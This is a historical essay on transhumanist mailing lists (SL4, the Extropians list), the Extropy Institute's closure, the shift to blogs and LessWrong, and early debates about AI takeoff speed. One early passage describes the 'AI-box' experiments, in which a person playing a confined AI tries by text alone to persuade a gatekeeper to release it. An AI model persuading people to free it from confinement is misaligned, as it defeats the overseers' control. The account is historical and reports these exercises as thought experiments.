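New members of SL4 introduced themselves by describing their work, education and relevant reading. The introductions gave writers some idea of how much to explain, which was hard to know on a list with hundreds of silent subscribers. Yudkowsky had included introductions in his plan for the Singularitarian list, and Dai later borrowed the practice from SL4 for the everything-list.

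Members also used SL4 to test ideas on one another. Justin Corwin reported his "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays an AI confined to a computer and tries by text alone to persuade another to release it, and he gave a partial transcript. Rolf Nelson's idea for deterring a hostile AI first appeared on SL4, and Dai had several long exchanges with Yudkowsky there. Readers still remembered these threads fondly in 2011.

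Worley's memories are less flattering. He recalls that Yudkowsky wrote a whole guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, out of frustration at Worley's inability to do some basic reasoning with it. Worley came to feel that the members were "all too stupid to help" with Friendly AI, even though many of them were convinced of the danger. If others felt the same, SL4 had become a place where people followed Yudkowsky's project and waited for him to explain it.

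The connection with SIAI also led to academic work. In 2006 Yudkowsky gave SL4 drafts of two chapters, one about AI and the other about biases in human judgment, that he had written for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume Bostrom was editing. He asked readers to report any gross mistakes while he could still correct them. People interested in superintelligence were still spread across several lists, and when Hibbard replied on 5 June, three years after his first critique, he copied his message to extropy-chat, wta-talk and the general-AI list.

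### The end of SL4

SL4's discussion moved to blogs. One member later explained that he was willing to subscribe to a mailing list but believed many of his potential readers were not, so he commented on Overcoming Bias instead. Yudkowsky was writing there too, and SL4 had much less to offer without him. Worley says the chat room similarly faded after Yudkowsky stopped visiting.

Yudkowsky had founded SL4 as a moderated list so that people would not have to go over the same ground, but by the end the moderation was not working and the discussions were repetitive. One longtime reader thought the worst thing about the list was how repetitive much of it was, and he named a lack of moderation as another of its bigger problems. New members still arrived with old questions, and email gave them no convenient way to find the earlier answers. The same reader suggested a categorised collection of the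 best messages, but it would have been more useful in 2001.

On 13 March 2011 this reader proposed formally closing the list, which he thought had been defunct for a long time. The response was mixed and muted. He followed up that spring with figures comparing SL4 to extropy-chat, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, which showed that LessWrong was about a thousand times more active. When somebody asked whether he would keep complaining until the list closed, he replied that he had already promised to leave after a month. He did leave, and said that only spam "of varying degrees of spamness" had followed his last message.

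People worried more about losing the old messages than about losing the list. They wanted to keep linking to particular posts, and the Internet Archive's copy ran only to February 2009. The reader who had proposed closure expected sl4.org to disappear by 2030 at the latest, because somebody would have to keep paying for the domain name.

Dai offered to move the archives of SL4 and the Extropians list to Google Groups. He needed the original emails to do this, but his own copies of SL4 went back only to 2002. He had asked Yudkowsky for the rest a few years earlier and received no answer. Another reader supplied a copy of the website, but to use it Dai would have had to convert thousands of web pages back into emails. The SL4 archive now on Dai's site consists of web pages generated in July 2013.

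## The Extropy Institute's closure and the replacement list

Unlike SL4, which depended on one person, the Extropians list had an institute behind it. But by 2000 the institute had very little money and relied on the spare time of people with other jobs. It closed in May 2006, when its board declared its work more or less finished.

### What the Institute produced

Few figures survive for the Institute's finances or membership, so its publications and conferences are the best rough measure of how much it could do. The magazine left print first. More (1997) announced in *Extropy Institute* that *Extropy*, then in its tenth year, would move to the web at the end of November. The latest back issue for sale was number 17, so the magazine had averaged about two issues a year.

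More also reported that 165 people had attended Extro-3, the Institute's third conference, in San Jose that August, with Eric Drexler as the main speaker. More planned to hold Extro-4, on extending the human life span, in August 1998, but it took place in 1999. Extro-5 followed in June 2001. Two subscribers put its attendance at about 100, but More corrected them, giving an initial estimate of 180. If his estimate was right, Extro-5 drew slightly more people than Extro-3 had in 1997, although by 2001 some of the Institute's supporters were complaining that its email list was hardly extropian any more.

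Extropy Institute said in its *Transhumanist FAQ*, which dates from 2003 or later, that it was planning an Extro-6, but the conference never took place. Vita-More's closure letter lists only the first five Extro conferences and one later event, the VP (Vital Progress) Summit of 2004, which she described as a response to a conservative backlash against new technology. The Institute therefore held three conferences in the four years to June 2001 and one summit in the next five.

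The FAQ looks unfinished. A surviving copy has a long answer on whether longer lives would overpopulate the planet, but no answer to the question about the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Members of the Extropians list had been arguing about those dangers for more than a decade, so there was plenty of material, and presumably nobody had found the time to write it up.

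### Money and volunteers

In *Extropy Institute needs you!*, posted on 29 December 1999, More (1999) asked the list for money. The Institute had a record number of members if he counted almost 1,000 people with free electronic memberships, but it had fewer paying members than three years earlier. Many extropians had done well that year from strong job and stock markets, yet the Institute's revenues were low and it was paying substantial interest on old debts. Moving its publications online had cut its costs.

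Price does not seem to have been the main obstacle to membership. Regular dues for Americans were $95 in the notice of November 1997 and $55 by the end of 1999. (The $30 that More quoted elsewhere in 1997 was the student rate in the November notice.) More's explanation was that non-members could use most of the Institute's information and forums as easily as members. The email list was its most popular service, and anybody could read it for free.

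More had tried to give paying members something extra by dividing the list in two (More, 1998, *Extropians list to become two lists*). Anyone could discuss anything on Extropians-Open, including "the basics", while paying members would discuss ideas in depth on Extropians-Select. This would have moved some of the best conversation out of public view if it had worked, but it probably didn't work very well. When More listed members' benefits in December 1999, he mentioned the newsletter and entry to the last conference but not the private list. Either it had lapsed or he didn't expect it to persuade anybody to join.

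Some people who did join felt neglected. In October 2000 a member, Ian Arcatling, warned the list that anyone who sent the Institute money "might as well flush it down the toilet". He had spent half a year emailing its representatives before one of them confirmed that his fee had arrived. In *ExI Membership*, Russell (2000) replied that dues made the conferences possible. Russell, who had become operations officer a few weeks earlier, personally guaranteed that members would hear from the Institute regularly.

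More (2000), in *ExI memberships*, wrote the next day that he could understand such complaints. He had once been an employee of the Institute and had done much more work for it, but not for "quite some time", and its funds were extremely limited. He offered a free extra year to dissatisfied members who had missed Extro-4. He also said he wanted an Institute that depended less on him or on any tiny group.

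He was still working on this in December 2001. More (2001), in *What can we do for you?*, described an "unprecedented reworking and rejuvenation" of the organisation. He asked subscribers what kept them from joining, giving money or helping with projects, and whether the Institute did anything that discouraged them. Anyone who wanted to criticise More personally could write to Russell, who would remove their name before passing the criticism on.

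By the time of the FAQ, the Institute had moved from California to Austin, Texas. Its reorganisation had produced an impressive list of names, with a board of six, an "action team" of fourteen, and a council of advisors that included Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The list does not show how many hours anyone worked.

The Institute's finances after 2001 are even less clear. Vita-More's closure letter referred readers to a Strategic Plan 2006 for the factors the board had considered, but no membership, budget or staffing figures from that plan have turned up, nor have any tax filings. José Luis Cordeiro, who was on the board when it voted, made the most direct statement several years later in *The Principles of Extropy*, where he wrote that the Institute had "little financial support" and was too far ahead of its time. That fits More's appeals, though Cordeiro gave no amounts.

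### The change of 2003

Accounts of how the Extropians list became extropy-chat are short and vague. In the discussion under *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, Adrian Tymes wrote that the old list "ran into technical hiccups" and "then got reconstituted on a new platform". He did not say what the fault was or who fixed it. In its FAQ, the Institute said only that it had renamed the list.

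David McFadzean may have done the work. He sat on the Institute's board and had built most of the software around the list. In April 2002 he announced a web bulletin board that held every message since July 1996 and already had an account for everyone who had ever posted. McFadzean explained in *ExI BBS* that he had written a gateway that copied messages between the board and the list. This was convenient for readers, but it was also another piece of custom software for a volunteer to maintain, which was why the Institute had given up its original list program. It is unclear whether the gateway had anything to do with the hiccups.

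Extropy-chat ran on Mailman, a standard program that gives a mailing list web pages for subscribing and reading old messages. Anyone could join, including non-members. More importantly, the new list had six moderators, whereas Russell had administered the old one. Subscribers had been asking for closer supervision since at least 1999, but by the time they got it, many of the people who had wanted it had left.

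Nobody seems to have recorded how long the interruption lasted. The gap between the two archives, probably under five months, is only an upper limit, because subscribers may have continued to exchange messages for some of that time without anyone archiving them.

Tymes regards extropy-chat as a continuation of the old list. He called the newer archive "canonical in practically every sense" and pointed out that he had posted on the old list, watched the change and posted on the new list in its first month. Other members' posts also support this view. Hal Finney, a member since 1991, was still there almost fifteen years later. In *no electronics at Singularity Summit???*, Finney (2006) sent extropy-chat a newspaper article about professors who wanted students to put away their laptops. Yudkowsky and More also posted on the new list, and More was still posting there in 2013.

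These members are famous and their messages are easy to find, so they are weak evidence about the hundreds of less famous ones. But the new list had the same owner and purpose as the old one and at least some of the same people, and the Institute treated it as the old list under a new name, so Tymes is probably right that the two were one list. Even so, extropy-chat carried only about half of the old list's traffic.

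### The announcement of May 2006

*Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More, 2006) told subscribers on 3 May that the board had voted unanimously to close the Institute because it considered the mission "essentially completed". The Institute had set out to develop a philosophy of transhumanism, encourage debate about improving the human condition, and build a culture of activists who would take these ideas to the public. Vita-More listed the magazine, the *Principles of Extropy*, the conferences, the two email lists and appearances in the press and on television as evidence of success. The website would become a reference library.

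The Institute announced in a heading in *Next Steps* (2006), on its own site, that it was "closing its doors and opening a window for a proactive future". Its board members intended to go on promoting the Proactionary Principle, roughly the idea that people should go ahead with new technologies and solve the problems as they arise. It is meant as the opposite of the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back from an innovation until they have good reason to think it safe. Vita-More hoped the Proactionary Principle would help bridge the gap between conservatives and people who favoured progress.

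This was a smaller change of direction than it sounds. In May 2000 the Extropy Institute (2000) had answered Bill Joy's warning about extinction with a press release against giving up genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics or AI, in which More argued that giving them up would be unethical and would not help people survive. The Proactionary Principle turned that attitude into a general rule. But it didn't address the question Yudkowsky and others had come to care about most, which was how to build a superintelligence that would not kill everyone, and Vita-More's letter does not mention AI.

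Outside reactions were friendly, with some scepticism about the official reason for closing. *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006), by a libertarian writer at History News Network, put the word "victory" in quotation marks. *Extropy Institute Closes*, a notice in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, praised the Institute's "hard ground-breaking intellectual work". Its writer had never been a member, but his number plate read EXTROPY. He thought transhumanism had become prominent enough for the political theorist Francis Fukuyama to denounce it as the world's most dangerous idea, which is some evidence that the Institute had brought its ideas to the public.

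*Chapter's End*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, is the most informative contemporary account of the closure. Its writer had entered the movement through the Institute's forums and was grateful to the Institute. He called the closure "a post-hoc official stamp" on something that had ended a few years earlier. By then, he thought, the Institute was clearly not going to try to expand as the Foresight Institute had.

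He did accept that the Institute had succeeded. He recalled telling More and Vita-More privately, at about the time they settled the Proactionary Principle, that the Institute had "essentially achieved its original goals". As evidence, he said that radical life extension had moved from small forums to the evening news, and that people were raising money on a large scale for research into it. The official explanation and his own are therefore partly compatible, since an organisation can succeed in spreading an idea and still lack the money or energy to do more with it.

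"Essentially completed" would have been a strange description of the superintelligence debates in 2006, though. More people had heard of the subject, but nobody had settled how fast an AI might improve itself or how to give it safe goals. The board could close the Institute without answering those questions partly because other organisations were already working on them.

### The organisations that took over

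The World Transhumanist Association, a general membership organisation for transhumanists, did the work most like the Institute's but did not share its economic views. The extropian FAQ allowed for considerable disagreement about the role of government, but ruled out socialist extropians along with Stalinist, fascist and theocratic ones. After 1998, anyone who wanted transhumanism without those exclusions could join the Association instead. How many people joined for that reason is unknown.

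The two organisations competed for members and volunteers from the same small population, but some of their leaders worked for both. Cordeiro was a director of each. The Association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, and Vita-More, the Institute's last president, later chaired it.

SIAI took over the subject of superintelligence well before the Institute closed. The Institute's FAQ said that not all transhumanists found the idea of a singularity useful, and referred readers who wanted good information about it to Kurzweil's website and SIAI. Sabine Atkins, a member of the Institute's action team, was a founder of SIAI. In December 1999, More gave his "biggest thanks" to her co-founder Brian Atkins for a contribution that paid for work on the Institute's website. Seven months later, Brian Atkins was helping to start SIAI. He may have continued to support both, but the Institute was small and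 had old debts, so any drop in his donations would have mattered.

By the spring of 2006, SIAI was clearly more energetic than the Extropy Institute. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), sent to extropy-chat on 13 April, contained a press release for a public meeting about superintelligence that SIAI was organising with Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program. He urged people to reply quickly because seats were apparently going fast. Vita-More announced the Institute's closure on the same list ten days before the meeting. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* (2006) predicted that SIAI would bring interest and investment into its field, as Foresight had done. The blog would soon describe the Extropy Institute as having declined to take that step.

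Other groups had narrower purposes. "More, in *DNA India*", a 2013 message to extropy-chat, quotes a newspaper's timeline of transhumanism that lists eight organisations active by then. They include the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research on longer life, and the Lifeboat Foundation, which warns about existential risks. Two others, Foresight and the cryonics organisation Alcor, were older than the Institute and so were not its successors. In 2006, someone with a particular interest could usually find a group devoted to it, which left a general institute with less to do.

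### Whether weak management harmed the list

The closure came too late to explain the early decline of the Extropians list. Kennedy complained of unread messages in 1996, Sandberg made his count in 2001, and Rogers left in 2002. Extropy-chat continued after the Institute closed. If the Institute damaged the list, it must have done so earlier, by managing it badly or hardly managing it.

In November 1997 the Institute promised its most generous donors free access to "NodeNet forums", a planned set of discussions divided by subject. NodeNet was still an idea in June 1999, when More discussed how to improve the list in *New horizons for the Extropians list* (More, 1999), and he did not yet know whether the Institute could build it for the web. He had the most authority over the list, but he had no time to carry out the plan because he had to organise Extro-4.

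The Institute's reorganisation also caused some trouble. In November 2000 a woman called Olivia objected to the approval procedure that Yudkowsky expected to kill the list. She was told that the procedure was a response to recent abuses such as personal attacks, and that the reorganisation might bring other "transitional issues". A better-staffed institute could have dealt with the attackers instead of questioning everyone who wanted to join.

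But lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky kept SL4 on topic with a free host and his own spare time. The Extropians list lacked somebody who would read it every day and tell people to stop off-topic arguments. The Institute's officers had little time for this, and they were also reluctant on principle, since they believed that order would emerge without much interference. With the same beliefs, a richer Institute might have built a better website but still allowed the arguments about guns to continue.

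The list may also have harmed the Institute. It was the Institute's most popular service, but it brought in almost no money, More himself considered it a bad advertisement, and it took up the time of the few people who might have improved either the list or the Institute.

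## The move from mailing lists to blogs

In April 2000 Mike Linksvayer attended a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, and sent the Extropians list a long report. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec expected machine intelligence to develop quickly, the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza expected it to develop slowly, and Bill Joy wanted people to give up dangerous technologies. Linksvayer was eager to hear why Kurzweil thought software was improving roughly as hardware was, but Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. In 2006 Linksvayer posted the report on his blog under its original date.

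The report began as a reply to another subscriber, Ken Clements, and the blog copy still opens with two lines from him about whom the organiser had left off the panel. Subscribers in 2000 could have read Clements's message first, but readers who find the blog copy through a search engine start partway through the exchange.

### List members with their own websites

Other people from the list wrote new material for the web. Perry Metzger began a blog in July 2004. The subscriber called Reason had moved earlier and told the list why.

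On 4 July 2001 Reason wrote that "Mailing lists have ADD", because members forgot topics roughly three posts after they came up. He thought bulletin boards were better for several discussions at once. He was planning a website called the Longevity Meme to campaign for longer lives, and expected the basics to take about $500 and a month of his time. He thought its community would need a clear purpose, a steady supply of new topics and two or three charismatic moderators. He still valued the list as a place to find people and spread general ideas.

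In 2004 Reason started Fight Aging! as an outgrowth of The Longevity Meme, which ran from 2001 to 2011. In a post there about the Extropy Institute's closure, he credited the Institute's forums with leading him to start a website, and said that everything meaningful he had done in the movement followed from that. He had begun moving to the web when traffic on the list was near its peak, and he gave reasons related to the format and did not mention the quarrels.

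George Dvorsky, a Canadian transhumanist, started a blog called Sentient Developments. He said in Gizmodo that he had hoped to steer transhumanism away from a *Brave New World* future. Much of what he published could equally have gone to a mailing list. For instance, Dvorsky (2006) advertised a talk in Toronto by the philosopher Mark Walker on whether very long lives are inevitable and good. This was presumably the same Mark Walker who had proposed E-values for the Extropians list.

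### What changed for someone with a long argument

Suppose someone had a ten-part argument about why a superintelligence might be dangerous. On the Extropians list, part one would arrive among sixty other messages, and replies to it would arrive in the same form. By the time he sent part two, people might be arguing about a side remark in part one, and anyone who had been away for a week would have missed the beginning. He would have to repeat himself or assume that readers remembered the earlier parts.

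On a blog, a writer chose the subjects and their order. Each post could link to earlier ones, and someone who arrived a year later could start at the beginning. Readers had chosen to follow that writer, and their objections appeared in comments below the post, where they did not interrupt the argument.

From 1996, each message in the list's public archive had its own permanent web page, and search engines found these pages. In July 2001, Reason replied to a newcomer who had discovered the list that way and who mentioned "antiaging research" as the kind of thing to search for. But to join in, the newcomer had to subscribe and receive every message on every topic, whereas a visitor to a blog could read one essay and leave a comment under it.

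nameandnature (2008), a blogger who was working back through the old posts on Overcoming Bias, shows how this worked in practice. By October 2008 he had linked to them so often in his own comments elsewhere that he thought he should tell his readers about the site. Some of them already knew it. He could send people straight to the essay that made his point, and nobody had to join anything to read it.

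Blog comments drifted off topic, as mailing list threads had. In September 2007 Yudkowsky used his hundredth post on Overcoming Bias to explain why he was blogging. One reader wondered what left-of-centre people made of the site, and several others were soon discussing how to classify libertarians, socialists and the philosopher Max Stirner. The Extropians list would have sent this exchange to every subscriber, but on the blog it stayed in the comments under one post, and a new discussion began under the next day's post.

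### Overcoming Bias

Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, six months after the Extropy Institute announced its closure. The LessWrong Wiki's entry *Overcoming Bias* dates his first post, on how to join, to 20 November. Three days later, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice on Dvorsky's blog, listed Hanson, Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky as members of the group. At least four of the five had been regulars on the Extropians list. Overcoming Bias was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford.

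In a short autobiography, Hanson wrote that tenure, which he received in 2005, had allowed him to keep a varied research agenda and to start blogging. He did not mention the Extropians list in explaining why he began.

At first he didn't want to call it a blog. Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com* quotes him as saying that a "forum" suggested people talking mainly to each other and not minding if others listened or joined in, while a "blog" suggested people writing for readers. By that definition the Extropians list was a forum. Overcoming Bias had a few dozen authors, but it soon looked more like a blog because Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to its *About* page.

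The blog's official subject was bias, meaning systematic errors in reasoning. Hanson proposed that contributors spend a little less effort on each specific topic and a little more on how to be less biased in general. Other topics were welcome if they illustrated an important bias. This rule was narrower than any the Extropians list had, but it opened the discussion to people who had no interest in nanotechnology or cryonics and might never have subscribed to a transhumanist list.

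Blogging also suited Yudkowsky, who had complained in 1999 about having to argue over the basics with newcomers and could now spend months explaining them before he reached AI. In *Penguicon & Blook*, he planned to finish the long series on rationality first, which he thought would take at least another two months. He might then spend a month or two on transhumanist subjects, either on SIAI's blog or on Overcoming Bias "if the readers really want that". He could not write about whatever he liked on Overcoming Bias, since its readers had come for something else.

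Blogging also made Yudkowsky write faster, at something like the speed of email, and left him with material he could edit into chapters. He wrote in *Why I'm Blooking* that a formal paper took him four months of full-time work because he kept rereading and adjusting his earlier text, but that he could write most emails about as fast as he could type. ("Blooking" was his word for publishing a book as a series of blog posts.) In August 2007 he decided to write one post a day and tried to spend no more than an hour on each, or three if necessary. He kept this up while preparing two conference talks, though it cut into his sleep and exercise.

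Yudkowsky continued until May 2009, which at one post a day would be more than 600 posts. In *Overcoming Bias*, he reported about 250,000 pageviews a month. A mailing list with 500 subscribers and 60 posts a day delivers 900,000 messages a month, but most subscribers presumably deleted most of them, whereas a pageview usually meant that someone had chosen to open the page.

### Votes and karma on LessWrong

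Only a small group could publish on Overcoming Bias, but LessWrong let its readers publish too. People date its founding to either February or March 2009, probably because it opened in stages. A test version went up in February. *Timeline of the rationality community* quotes a notice that only administrators could post at first, while Yudkowsky waited to see how threading and voting affected the tone of the comments. Ordinary members could post from 5 March. Yudkowsky moved his old posts to the new site and forwarded the old addresses, so existing links still worked.

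Yudkowsky (2009) explained the voting system in *About Less Wrong*, a page that he or others later revised. Each vote for or against a comment changed its score by one point, and a vote on a post on the main site counted for ten. These points made up a member's "karma". Members needed 20 points to post on the main site, and a newcomer could earn them from votes on comments alone. If a comment's score fell to −3, the site hid its text from most readers unless they clicked on it. Editors chose which posts to put on the front page, and popularity was only one of their criteria.

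LessWrong's comment voting solved several problems that had made the rating schemes on the Extropians list fail. Spike Jones had wanted readers to score people, but LessWrong's readers scored individual comments, so a good argument and a bad joke by the same person could get different scores. The voting buttons were next to the text, so nobody had to visit a second website to vote. The worst offenders could still ignore their scores, as Brian Atkins had predicted, but readers would no longer see their comments, and the offenders could not start discussions on the main site. The rules also advised members against writing long, thoughtful replies to trolls, because most readers would never see those replies.

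Yudkowsky's April 2009 essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* explains why he thought a forum needed this. It describes knowledgeable people talking on a forum until a fool joins. The conversation gets slightly worse, especially if the others feel obliged to correct him. Then a second fool joins, the two start talking to each other, and the members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave. In 2002, Rogers had given much the same account of the Extropians list.

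Yudkowsky thought people failed to stop this because they were reluctant to give anyone power over the group and because moderators doubted themselves too much. He wrote that he had seen rationalist communities die because they trusted their moderators too little. He did not name them, but the Extropians list may have been one, since he had argued for stronger moderation there in 2000 and 2002. Karma let members share the job of moderating. He told readers who hesitated to downvote a seemingly poor comment that their judgment would be right at least nine times out of ten, but he gave no evidence for this figure.

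The danger was that members would downvote opinions they disliked. The rules limited each member's downvotes to four times their own karma, so someone with 50 points could cast 200. This stopped newcomers from burying everyone else's comments, but it gave the most power to hide comments to members the community already liked. At least one critic on the site complained that a highly rated elite controlled it this way. On the Extropians list, by contrast, Samantha Atkins could keep opposing the war in Afghanistan whatever replies she received, and every subscriber still got her messages.

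Karma also couldn't keep good writers on LessWrong, though the voting system worked throughout. A blog that depends on a few writers can empty much as a mailing list does. According to the EA Forum's history of LessWrong, around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to writing fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, another of the site's most popular authors, started his own blog. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Worley remembers the later years of the first LessWrong as little more than links and a few people trying to keep the site going, until a relaunch revived it.

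### The Cypherpunks and academic lists

Other lists declined without the Extropians' particular quarrels. In November 2001, while Atkins and Clark were arguing about Afghanistan, John Gilmore removed the Cypherpunks list from the computer that first hosted it. Hettinga (2001) forwarded a news article by Will Rodger about the removal in *R.I.P. Cypherpunks*. Gilmore, whom Rodger described as a co-founder, had written that the list "degenerated a long time ago" and that he had no idea why more than 500 people still received it.

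The list carried on from other machines, and Tim May replied the same day. LinuxSecurity's *Tim May's Insights on The Future of The Cypherpunks Mailing List* (2001) reproduces his message. May thought that lists had life cycles and that the Cypherpunks list had peaked in 1993 and 1994. Its members were then fighting the Clipper chip, an American government plan to keep copies of the keys to people's encrypted communications, and many of them were meeting the list's ideas for the first time. By 1995 breakaway lists were forming and the subject was drifting. People who had found the ideas exciting moved on a few years later, and some joined or founded companies.

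"Life cycle" describes the decline more than it explains it, because new people could in principle have kept the list at its peak. But boredom and new jobs were also the reasons Rogers gave when he left the Extropians list seven months later. Peter Wayner, a writer on cryptography, told Rodger that the subject had also become too big for any single list to be its centre. By then, people who cared about life extension, nanotechnology or AI could have said the same of the Extropians list.

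Neither May nor the people Rodger interviewed mentioned blogs. The Cypherpunks who left for other forums went to other mailing lists, including a moderated one about cryptography that Perry Metzger ran. May disliked such lists and called them their owners' "private fiefdoms". John Young, another veteran, thought they had more or less withered under moderation because people left when everything became serious. Both men were defending the list they had stayed on, but Young's remark is still a reason to doubt that firmer moderation alone would have kept the Extropians list lively.

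*The end of mailing lists?* (2009) quotes a report by Jeffrey R. Young in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* on the historian T. Mills Kelly, who had argued on his own blog that scholars were leaving email lists for blogs, wikis, Twitter and Facebook. Young looked at some of the largest academic lists and found signs of "enduring life", so Kelly may have been generalising from the lists he knew. Individual histories fit Kelly's account better. Scientific American's *Eight is eternity* (2012) describes how its writer spent years on Usenet, an older system of public discussion groups, before starting a blog in 2004, and felt like a newcomer compared with his friends.

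### Whether blogs caused the decline

If blogs had emptied the Extropians list, people should have started blogging before the list got worse. For the most part they did not.

| Period | Approximate posts a day | Websites started by people from the list |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 to spring 2003 | Mostly 55 to 70 | The Longevity Meme (2001) |
| Late 2003 to May 2006 | 28 | Metzger's blog and Fight Aging! (2004) |
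| After May 2006 | 14, averaged over two decades | Overcoming Bias (2006), LessWrong (2009) |

Most of the complaints date from the first period. Sandberg made his count five years before Overcoming Bias started, and Rogers had left by mid-2002. Worley also remembers a lull in the community before the blog began.

The second period is harder to interpret because traffic halved at about the time the list changed software and some of its members took up blogging. The effects of these two changes can't be separated using the traffic figures alone, but a few bloggers could hardly account for the whole drop of thirty posts a day.

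Blogs are a much better explanation for why the discussion didn't come back. By 2006 anyone who had left because of the volume could have returned to a quieter list with more moderators. But a person with a careful new argument about AI could now publish it on a blog where Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were all contributors, where strangers would find it, and where newer posts would not bury it by evening. Sending it to extropy-chat would have reached fewer of the people they wanted to convince. Each writer who chose the blog for these reasons made the list a little less useful to the next one. Much of what Bradbury had wished for in 2001 now existed on a website separate from the list.

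### Equal standing and quick replies

The Extropians list sent every message to every subscriber, so when Finney questioned Vinge's claims about posthumans in 1998, his message reached them in the same form as Vinge's. If Vinge had made those claims on a blog and Finney had replied in a comment, people who read only the post would have missed the reply. A commenter could start his own blog, but he would then have to find readers. The copy of Dvorsky's notice about Overcoming Bias has no comments.

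In blog comments, some correspondents also became an audience. Under Yudkowsky's post about blooking, one reader asked how he spent an average day, how much of it he spent thinking about AI, how consciousness arises in a mind, and when he would post the videos of his conference talks. No other comment answers him, and several are from admirers, one of whom had bought two physics textbooks after realising he did not understand gravity. On the Extropians list, Yudkowsky had been an ordinary subscriber, and people told him when they thought he was wrong.

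Full-length replies took longer on blogs than by email. Finney had emailed a reply to Dai's argument about identical experiences within hours. Blog comments could be just as quick, but when two bloggers answered each other in posts, at one post a day each, an exchange took a day or two. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued this way in 2008, which gave them time to write carefully, while everyone else replied in the comments.

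## Arguments about superintelligence that moved to new forums

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of takeoff on the Extropians list ten years before they did so on Overcoming Bias, so that argument clearly moved. Other cases are harder to judge, because people who think about superintelligent machines tend to encounter the same problems whether or not they have read each other's work.

### A test for "moved"

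An argument counts as having moved only if the same person restated it in another forum or a later text cites the list's discussion of it.

Damien Sullivan, a subscriber, told the list in September 1998 that companies were already a kind of superintelligence. A firm could build a Boeing 747, he argued, though he had heard that no one person could fully understand one. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom denied that corporations are superintelligences. He thought they were too loosely integrated to count as intellects and worse than individuals at many things. His example was that you cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom cited a collection of writings from the 1998 debate, but for a different claim. He may have had Sullivan in mind, but corporations are an obvious objection to his definition, and he could have heard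 it anywhere.

The test probably misses some real cases. In March 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gave LessWrong readers a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI. According to comments on the timeline, the website hosting the old list archive was set to keep search engines from indexing it, so Wei Dai made a copy that Google could index. Someone who half remembered a good post from 1999 would have had trouble finding it to give credit. In another comment, a reader doubted that most members had much interest in history for its own sake.

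### Speed of takeoff

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it. For the 1998 debate, he therefore invited 34 people, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, Marvin Minsky and the statistician I. J. Good, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen people commented and Vinge responded. Anyone could then join in on the Extropians list for two weeks.

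On 7 September, in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean that life after the singularity would be unknowable, and wanted to discuss timing instead. Yudkowsky invited him to attack the hypothesis that a mind roughly five times as capable as a human would very quickly reach nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence. He added that the valid reasons for believing this were accessible only through technical knowledge.

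Hanson answered in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Hanson, 1998) that he had enough technical background to understand any reasons Yudkowsky might offer. He asked what "billions of times" measured, since computers were already that much faster than people at arithmetic, and suggested measuring a mind by the income it could earn from solving real problems. He also asked why, if so many experts agreed with Yudkowsky, he could find no published analysis in favour of explosive growth.

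These were fair questions, but income is an awkward measure for the case Yudkowsky had in mind. A machine that takes what it needs has no reason to earn a wage, so its income would not reflect its power.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what progress in AI consists of. Hanson thought it took "lots of little insights", which people accumulate over years of reading and experience, and said Yudkowsky's analysis rested on a few big wins. Yudkowsky replied that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone. He also said that with computing power equal to one human brain and a Manhattan Project, he could probably build a transhuman AI within five years.

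Sullivan found a weak point in the feedback argument. In the posts that Finney and colleagues left behind, he noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that this feedback had produced steady doubling for years. He could see how better tools would let the doubling continue, but not why growth should become explosive.

How quickly an AI could improve itself depends on how hard each further improvement is. Suppose each improvement makes the AI 10% better at improving itself. If the next 10% takes the same time, growth is exponential. If it takes less time, growth speeds up until something stops it, and if it takes more, growth slows down. All three cases involve feedback, so the presence of feedback doesn't show which one is right.

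Hanson accepted that fast growth was possible. Three months before the debate, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) had described two ways the world economy could grow. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for having things now limits how much they invest. In the fast mode, only the world's total wealth limits investment. He thought historical trends pointed to a switch to the fast mode in about 150 years.

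On SL4, Goertzel used the difference between hard and gradual takeoffs to explain the quarrel over Hibbard's proposals in 2003. In January 2004 another member argued that Darwinian competition was unlikely to govern superintelligences, because natural selection uses up the variation it depends on and intelligence optimises much faster. Metzger, who had started the Extropians list, disagreed. He said that the real world has billions of species, that companies and investment strategies evolve without genes, and that competition for limited resources would still apply pressure in the future.

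If Metzger was right, no single AI could leave the competition behind. Yudkowsky did not accept the comparison. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a later essay about how his ideas had changed, he wrote that it drove him "up the wall" when people called both natural selection and design by intelligent minds "evolutionary", because only intelligence looks ahead. Yudkowsky's side of the takeoff argument therefore has a link through SL4, but there is no sign that Hanson's does. Hanson seems to have carried his views more or less directly from the list to his blog.

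The debate on Overcoming Bias began in late 2008, when people were already calling a very fast takeoff "foom". A book by Hanson and Yudkowsky collects the posts, along with guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman.

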